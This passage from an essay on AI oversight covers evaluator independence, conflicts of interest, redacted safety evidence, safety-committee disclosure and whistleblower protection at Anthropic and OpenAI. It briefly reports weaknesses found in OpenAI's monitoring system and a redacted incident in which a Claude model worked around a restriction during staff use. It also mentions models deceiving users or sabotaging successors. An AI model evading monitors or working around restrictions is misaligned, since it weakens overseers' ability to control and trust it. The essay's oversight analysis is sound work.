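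METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months. If the $10 million is part of that total, it is about a seventh, which is enough to disclose but probably not enough to give the funder control of METR. A larger gap is that METR's donation rule bars employees of AI companies from donating but doesn't mention investors, so it apparently allows donations from investors who own many more shares than some of the employees it excludes. METR thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, for donations, though nothing suggests that these donors have tried to influence METR.

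Gyges cites a figure of about 35 employees for METR and jokes that it may have very few relevant staff, but METR's website names about 25 technical staff. Anthropic, however, has thousands of employees, and the six people METR has sent there are already about a sixth of METR's workforce. They can examine a few important questions in depth but can't watch everything Anthropic does.

Anthropic's ability to end the arrangement is harder to fix. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money to survive, but it does need access to do the work its donors are paying for. Removing METR after a critical report would be embarrassing for Anthropic, particularly after Amodei promised permanent access. But Anthropic could also answer METR's questions slowly or give the next interesting project to someone else, which would be much harder for outsiders to notice.

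Gyges also accuses Amodei of a "malicious lie" for comparing METR to a bank supervisor, and METR of complicity for not correcting him. The evidence doesn't support this. A bad analogy doesn't prove bad intent, and Amodei's essay named METR only as an example of an evaluator. METR had already said, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. That statement answers the accusation that METR misled people, but it also rather supports Gyges's main conclusion, at least for the period before METR began working inside the company.

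METR's behaviour since then is mildly reassuring. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would have put that somewhere less prominent.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, including conditions meant to protect independence. Among other things, the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and whether any of its staff on the project also work for the company or a direct competitor. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it works under at OpenAI.

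Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is "full of loopholes" despite being about 19 pages long. Its employment question covers only current employment, so it misses someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

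While METR was assessing Anthropic before its share sale, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. But disclosure doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to please a prospective employer. Under US professional rules for accountants, an auditor who is discussing a job with a client has to tell the firm and leave that audit. It would be easy to apply the same rule to embedded assessors.

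Past jobs are a less clear-cut conflict of interest. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. Bak-Coleman complains that the report's checklist doesn't mention his recent employment at OpenAI. It should, since it would take one line. But barring everyone who has worked at an AI developer in the past four years would be a mistake, because they are among the few people who know where a developer might hide a problem.

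Another gap is that AEF-1 doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though it requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

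Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a good sign about Goodfire's motives, but OpenAI could make a better offer, and that possibility would give Goodfire's owners a reason to stay on good terms with it.

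The conflict matters less than it might, because Goodfire mainly reports its findings to OpenAI's own researchers rather than judging the company in public, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He seems to be right, since the usual test for an oversight role excludes people who help build the model. OpenAI may get a safer model out of it, but it shouldn't count Goodfire as an independent check.

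Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's treatment of friends and colleagues, and its failure to address donors' stakes in AI companies or the use of future access to influence evaluators. A disclosure form probably can't solve the last problem, because every evaluator hopes to be invited back and would have to make the same disclosure.

### Who should pay

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is in tension with this standard. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluations, while also saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

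Accenture is large enough to lose the evaluation contract without much trouble, but the loss would matter much more to Faculty, the business doing the work. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint group to help large companies use Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on them. A report that Claude was dangerous could hurt Accenture's own sales, so funding the evaluations from another source would solve only part of the problem.

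Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" of AI. Other industries have had the same problem for decades, and economists have tested one solution.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to get a yearly environmental audit from a private company that they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of the factories to a different system, and the rest hired auditors as before.

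Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so they no longer depended on the factory for payment. Independent technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the factories, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, while the back-checks put the true figure at about 59%. Many reported readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made the biggest cuts.

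This is much better evidence than exists for any oversight arrangement at an AI company, because the random selection rules out most other explanations. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

### What could work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A compulsory industry fund, like the one suggested earlier for overseers' salaries, could also pay the assessors. This doesn't require a large supply of assessors, and it would remove the most obvious problem with Accenture. It would help less with METR, which already refuses developers' cash but still depends on them for access and tokens. The fund could buy the tokens, but only the company, or a government that can compel it, can provide the access.

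Back-checks could work well for some questions. In one way they are easier for AI than for pollution, because smoke disperses, while a company can save an exact copy of a model. A second team could repeat a test on that copy months later and compare the results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. According to EconoTimes, she also said that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The second team would therefore need much the same access as the first, which is expensive and adds to the security risk.

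Other questions can't be checked this way. A factory's emissions can be measured against a legal limit, but there is no similar limit for the risk that a model will sabotage its successor, and two honest experts can disagree about the same evidence. An assessor who wants to please an AI company can do so without making up numbers, by asking easier questions or by describing a result as "limited evidence of risk" instead of "weak evidence of safety". Because these judgments are hard to check, paying assessors for accuracy would also be difficult.

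Random assignment would be the hardest part to copy. Many auditors in Gujarat could measure the same pollutants, but OpenAI's four assessors have different skills and couldn't swap jobs. Developers also have good reason to vet anyone who will see their secrets. But random assignment could work on a small scale. If three organisations were qualified to test a model's safeguards and one was known to be lenient, a company that could choose could hire the lenient one every time. If an outside body vetted all three and drew lots, the company would get the lenient one a third of the time on average. Once there were enough assessors, that body could also rotate them between developers before they became too friendly with their hosts, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

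Gujarat's regulator could also punish the factories, and even order them to close, so an honest audit could cost them a lot of money. Embedded assessors at AI companies report to the public and sometimes to a board, neither of which puts quite the same pressure on a company. Honest reports might still change what a developer does, but the experiment doesn't show that they would without a regulator that can punish the company.

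Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The Gujarat reforms stopped factories from choosing or paying their auditors. Researchers tested these changes together, so their results don't show whether a proposal that changed only who pays the evaluators would work.

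## Reporting safety decisions when the evidence is confidential

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying its proceedings were confidential. Six months later he testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. This disclosure seems to have done no harm. A count of delays doesn't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model, so OpenAI could probably have published it all along.

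Much of what overseers see is sensitive. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't share everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

### Which secrets are worth keeping

The best reason to withhold evidence is that somebody could use it to hurt people. If testers find a series of questions that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, nobody should publish the questions. The company can still disclose how often its filters failed and whether it released the model anyway.

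Security is also a good reason to keep evidence confidential, but usually only for a limited time. A description of how to get past a company's monitors is dangerous until the company fixes them. For example, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July 2026. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, though METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

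Trade secrets are harder to judge because a competitor that learned which training methods worked could save months of expensive experiments. This justifies keeping the methods from competitors, but an assessor can still read them under a confidentiality agreement and take precautions against leaks. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name.

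Companies also worry that a frank safety assessment will be used against them in a lawsuit. They have a fair claim to keep their lawyers' advice private, and staff who expect their words to be read in court may stop writing candidly. But an ordinary test result isn't legal advice, and hiding one that would help an injured person prove the company knew about a danger mainly protects the company.

Kolter's reason was closest to the last one, candour. Committee members may speak more freely and change their minds more easily if nobody will quote them. That justifies keeping the discussion private for a while, but not withholding the result. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee announces its votes on the day of the decision, publishes minutes three weeks later, and releases full transcripts after about five years.

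One way to judge a confidentiality claim is to ask whether the company would hide the same kind of fact if it were flattering. A developer that advertises its good test scores can't credibly call the bad ones a trade secret. This won't identify a company that hides everything, but it will identify one that discloses selectively, which is probably more tempting.

### METR's assessment of research acceleration

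On 5 November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The pace of research matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could have much less time to notice and fix a problem.

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

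Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, placing them on the timeline at the date when most employees got access.

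Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

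A reader with only this evidence could reasonably believe that Anthropic had barely sped up. METR was more confident because it had seen other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table is much better than unexplained redactions because readers can see roughly which steps of the argument they have to take on trust.

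One of those steps is the claim that AI caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. Some evidence about the cause is public. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

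In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI "have been redacted". Although Cotra works at METR, she had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, so she too had to rely on the judgement of the colleagues who wrote it.

According to METR, Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. That is a safety reason if faster AI development is dangerous, but it is also a commercial reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. The reason seems strong for a detailed account of which training methods are improving fastest, since competitors could copy those methods. It seems weaker for information about bottlenecks, which would interest competitors but also any government trying to work out how much time it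 has.

Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa describes as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), publicly defended the redactions. He admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This put the RSO in the slightly awkward position of also having to defend hiding the evidence from competitors. METR didn't endorse the argument, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

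Redactions are at least visible to readers. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion, and the public knows this only because METR disclosed it. METR also warned that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, so its complaints are probably understated.

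### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors.

According to Brinsa, the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

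The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. Cotra explains that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In an amended share-sale filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

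The public wording was defensible as a best guess, since Anthropic thought its estimate was probably a bit high. But none of the good reasons for secrecy explains why Anthropic left out its uncertainty. Saying "roughly two, and possibly more" would have helped competitors no more than saying "not yet two". The public would only have learned that the company was close to its own limit and might have passed it.

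Anthropic went further elsewhere in the August report, redacting an entire incident. It had one of its Claude models review the report, and published the review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review ranked the incident among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and argued that the company could have published a more abstract account. A model isn't an independent reviewer of its own developer, and this review took 24 minutes, but Anthropic called the criticism fair. An abstract account might report that a model had worked around a restriction during staff use, how serious this was, and whether the monitors had detected it, without naming the system or the method.

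### The letter to Parliament

Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information.

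White gave the same two reasons as before, that the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

The reasons given don't justify a refusal this strong. The committee doesn't train AI models, and British parliamentary committees can take evidence in private. Committees sometimes leak, and politicians are less used to guarding technical secrets than METR is. Still, Anthropic could have offered to let a few members read the report in a secure room without taking notes, or to let METR brief them in confidence. White mentions neither option in the letter. Anthropic has let a handful of evaluators it invited see the evidence, but not the elected politicians who asked for it.

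Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post about recursive self-improvement (RSI), backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have liked fewer redactions in what METR published, but thinks they were worth accepting if METR couldn't have published anything without them. That seems right for METR, which had to agree terms with Anthropic to get any access, but Congress would not need Anthropic's agreement.

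### How METR dealt with earlier redactions

METR has usually reported fewer problems with redactions. After its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a forum comment. They covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

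By November, most of the best evidence was missing. METR had never looked this deeply before, and the deeper an assessor looks, the more of what it learns is confidential. The missing evidence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had become more secretive.

Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR could therefore compare what Anthropic knew with what the public would see, and it covered the redactions in its review. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. One of METR's stated criteria for these reviews was whether a report contained adequate information to support its claims.

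In those cases METR was judging cuts to someone else's document, whereas in November Anthropic was cutting METR's own. METR could say that the cuts mattered, but no independent party was responsible for deciding whether each one was justified.

A reviewer who checks redactions also needs to ask about omissions, because a company can leave sensitive material out of a report without redacting anything. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on Anthropic's February report, METR noted that Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

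### What assessors may publish

METR was fairly unrestricted compared with some of the assessors now working inside OpenAI. The table compares the terms that affect publication. A dash means that no term has been published.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI sees the report first and can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
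| Unreleased models | METR published some results | No results about internal-only models | – |
| Statements by staff | METR published some remarks from interviews | – | OpenAI must attest to them, or Apollo must establish the facts independently |
| Saying that restrictions mattered | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Full report | – | Goes to the SSC | – |

The assessor's most important right here is to say when restrictions affected its conclusions. Without it, the public would have no reason to doubt a conclusion the assessor endorsed, even if restrictions had affected it. The disclosure is most useful when it is specific, as in "OpenAI removed the evidence for our second claim." If the assessor can say only that "some redactions affected our conclusions", readers can't tell which conclusions were affected or how.

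Transluce has editorial control over its report, but the agreement lets OpenAI "request" redactions. It isn't clear what happens if Transluce refuses. The dispute could go to the SSC, but no published rule makes the committee's decision final.

 

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may well matter more than the redactions. Under that rule, METR couldn't have published its main chart of Anthropic's progress, because the chart included unreleased models. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users far more often than the released one, its public report will describe only the released one. The SSC, which has power over OpenAI, will get the full findings, but the public may have to wait until OpenAI releases the model, if it ever does.

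Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, deal with a different problem, which is how to handle unconfirmed claims from a company's staff. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that the company accidentally trained a model on the answers to a safety test, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can look for the answers in the training data, or ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

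There is a decent case for this rule, because engineers sometimes get things wrong and a company that formally attests to something false is in more trouble than an employee who misremembers. But it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can tell the public through Apollo. The rule works tolerably when there are records to check, but badly when an engineer says a manager told the team to stop looking, because people's memories may be the only evidence of that.

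### Private criticism with a deadline

A rule for auditors of US companies could suit some of these cases. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, the largest of them every year. The public part of each inspection report describes faults in particular audits without naming the audited companies. The PCAOB initially keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality controls private.

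The firm then has 12 months to fix those problems to the board's satisfaction. If it does, the criticisms stay private; otherwise, the PCAOB publishes them. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problems rather than dispute that they exist.

The process can take years. The PCAOB completed a report on the accounting firm Deloitte in May 2008 and published the part it had kept private in October 2011, after deciding that Deloitte hadn't done enough to fix the problems. AI developers release major models every few months, so a similar rule for them would need a much shorter deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, usually gives software makers 90 days before it publishes the details.

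In an AI version, an assessor might find that a developer's monitors miss some of the places where its agents run, and tell the company and its safety committee privately. The company would have 90 days to fix the gap, and the assessor would then repeat the test. If the gap remained, the assessor would publish that monitoring is incomplete and how serious this is, but not where the gap is, because revealing the location would harm the public as well as the company.

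The assessor should decide whether a fix is good enough, because a developer could otherwise close every case just before the deadline. The PCAOB has legal authority to make this decision. An assessor would need a contract that grants the same authority, and a developer could refuse to sign it or decline to renew it.

The public would never hear about problems that the company fixed on time, so people couldn't tell a company with two problems a year from one with 50. Publishing the number of private criticisms would help. The rule also doesn't fit a finding like METR's, because research acceleration isn't a fault that Anthropic can repair in 90 days. A fixed publication date would work better for such findings. Details of how Anthropic trained models in October 2026 will probably be worth much less to competitors in two years, so Anthropic could promise now to publish them then.

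### A quarterly register of decisions

The committee had formally requested two delays, but even in his testimony Kolter did not say how many reviews it had conducted. Two delays in four reviews would suggest a very active committee, while two in 100 would suggest a fairly relaxed one.

A developer could address this with a short public register. The example below is for an invented company whose five-member safety committee reviewed 12 decisions between January and March 2027. The company publishes the counts on 30 April and promises details later.

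| Decision | Reviews | Approved unchanged | Approved with conditions | Delayed | Committee overridden | Reviews with a recusal | Reviews with a dissent | Details due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue training | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 March 2028 |
| Allow staff use | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 September 2027 |
| Release | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 30 June 2027 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

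Readers learn that the committee approved half of the decisions without changes and wanted something different in the other half, and that the full board overrode it once, on a release decision. Members recused themselves twice, so the company's conflict-of-interest rule had some effect. These facts don't reveal how a model works or how to misuse it.

The counts don't show whether the delay to staff use lasted two days or two months, or whether the conditions were important safeguards or a request for better paperwork. A request for more data before the formal review could also hold up a launch without being recorded as a delay, and Kolter's committee has caused delays that way. The register also wouldn't count a case where managers withdrew a dangerous model because they expected the committee to reject it, even though that might be the committee's biggest success.

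A company could also improve its figures without changing its behaviour. One delay in seven release reviews is 14%, but if the company started counting 13 routine updates as separate reviews, the rate would fall to one in 20, or 5%. The register therefore needs a fixed definition of a review, and internal audit could compare the entries with the list of models the company deployed.

Small counts also vary by chance. Suppose the committee never changes its standards, and each release has a one-in-seven chance of a delay. A quarter with seven reviews would have no delays about 34% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. A newspaper could report that delays had doubled, or that the committee had stopped objecting, when the difference was due only to chance. Totals for the past four quarters would be steadier.

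Small numbers in a report can identify a case. If a company reports one override in a quarter when it launched only one major model, most people would guess that the override concerned that model. A recusal can reveal even more. If only one committee member owns shares in a testing company, that member's recusal suggests that the committee was discussing that company's tests.

Statistical agencies often protect people by leaving small numbers blank, but readers could easily work out some of the blanks in this register. If it showed two delays in total, none for training and one for staff use, the missing number for releases would have to be one. Almost all the numbers are small, so hiding every small one would leave the register nearly empty. The company could combine recusals across the year, which would lose little information. It should publish overrides even if everyone can guess which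 model was involved, because they are what the public most needs to know about.

The details due by the promised dates would supply some of the information missing from the counts. By 30 June, the company would have to name the release on which the board overrode the committee, and explain what the committee had wanted and why the board disagreed. It could still leave out instructions for getting past a filter. If the details were still dangerous to publish on the promised date, only the committee, not management, could extend it. The next register would list the extension with a reason and a new date.

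## Protecting employees who report safety concerns

A safety committee or trust mostly sees what management shows it, and an embedded assessor has to know what to ask for. When a team skips a test or ignores an alarm, its members are usually the first to know. If they keep quiet, an overseer with the power to delay a launch may never learn that there is a reason to delay it.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could have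 settled that dispute, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the House Democrats behind the October letter.

Most people who report a problem tell their employer first, which can expose them to retaliation. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that the person had reported internally first in 75% of successful whistleblower cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented.

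The two figures describe different groups, and the second doesn't mean that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation. If both described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer it as those who went straight to the regulator. A company can't easily punish someone for a report it never learned about. Still, an employee who reports internally takes a real risk.

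### Anthropic's reporting policy

In December 2025 Anthropic published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company wrote it for employees and directors, although AIWI thinks it also covers research partners and outside evaluators. People covered by the policy can report a suspected breach anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. In 2024 the reporting system gave each person who filed a report a random password, so they could log in again to answer questions or add documents without giving their name. People could also use the system from a personal device and after leaving the company.

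Anonymity helps less when only a few people have seen the evidence, because the company can guess who reported it. Those employees have to rely on the ban on retaliation. Anthropic says it treats an internal report of a breach as legally protected, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) was still trying to establish which law the company meant.

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receives the reports. Under the version of the framework in force that December, Anthropic had to investigate each one, correct any breach it confirmed, and keep a record. The RSO had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. The board therefore depended on the RSO to decide which cases were substantial.

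This works badly when the complaint is about the RSO's own decision. Suppose an employee believes the RSO approved a risk report that left out a failed test. The policy sends that complaint to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, instead. She is also a director and has enough authority to act on it. But her brother, the chief executive, approves risk reports jointly with the RSO. She might well investigate fairly, but an employee has to decide whether to risk a career by complaining before knowing whether she will. A director chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would be a better recipient.

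The policy also covers only breaches of the safety framework, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct. The framework's move away from fixed lists of safeguards has made breaches harder to identify. An employee who thinks the company followed every procedure and still reached a reckless conclusion may have no breach to report.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy two weeks before a California law began requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first major AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which is a little generous given the timing. But the law didn't require Anthropic to publish its policy, and the company went further by promising internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy.

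AIWI would also like Anthropic to publish how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous, and how often reporters suffer retaliation. These numbers would need care to interpret, because a year with no reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI published its policy more than a year before Anthropic. Before that, in March 2024, it had announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter that June calling for better protection. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and the freedom to go public if that failed.

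Anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI. Five senators then asked Altman about employee agreements that might have stopped staff from reporting risks to regulators, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which covers concerns in general, not only breaches of the company's safety framework.

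At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments about their internal channels for reporting safety concerns. These channels may be good, but outsiders can't check them, and job candidates can't compare them before accepting an offer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

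OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

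The researchers replied in an open letter to the SSC and two other groups that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They gave these accounts of their dismissals in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in social media posts.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
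| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang added that she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information about OpenAI's Astra model. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but said the company had never raised it with them.

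According to the House Democrats, OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR.

A company can reasonably want a record of what its staff tell outside investigators. But using disappearing messages doesn't prove that anyone shared a secret, and it makes it harder for either side to prove what the messages contained. Neither side has published evidence of what the researchers shared or which rule, if any, they broke.

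OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak says the company wouldn't tell him in writing what he had done. It may have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, but those reasons don't explain why it wouldn't put them in writing for him. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it wouldn't because the firings were "pretextual".

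That accusation is also unproven, and the three cases don't fit a single explanation very well. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her had nothing to do with METR. Even if the company punished Korbak for talking to METR, that wouldn't show why it fired Wang.

### The effect on the remaining staff

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues had left by then and had an obvious interest in the dispute, so this is weak evidence of how most staff felt. But staff could have this fear even if OpenAI hadn't retaliated against anyone. An engineer who can't tell which of Korbak's conversations led to his firing may sensibly avoid having any like them.

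The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The memo also said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research made the rule clearer, and the employees approved to talk to Apollo are probably safer than Korbak was. The agreement does little to protect other employees, because Apollo must still involve the company before having any substantive conversation with them.

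The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November for the answers.

### Who is protected under California law

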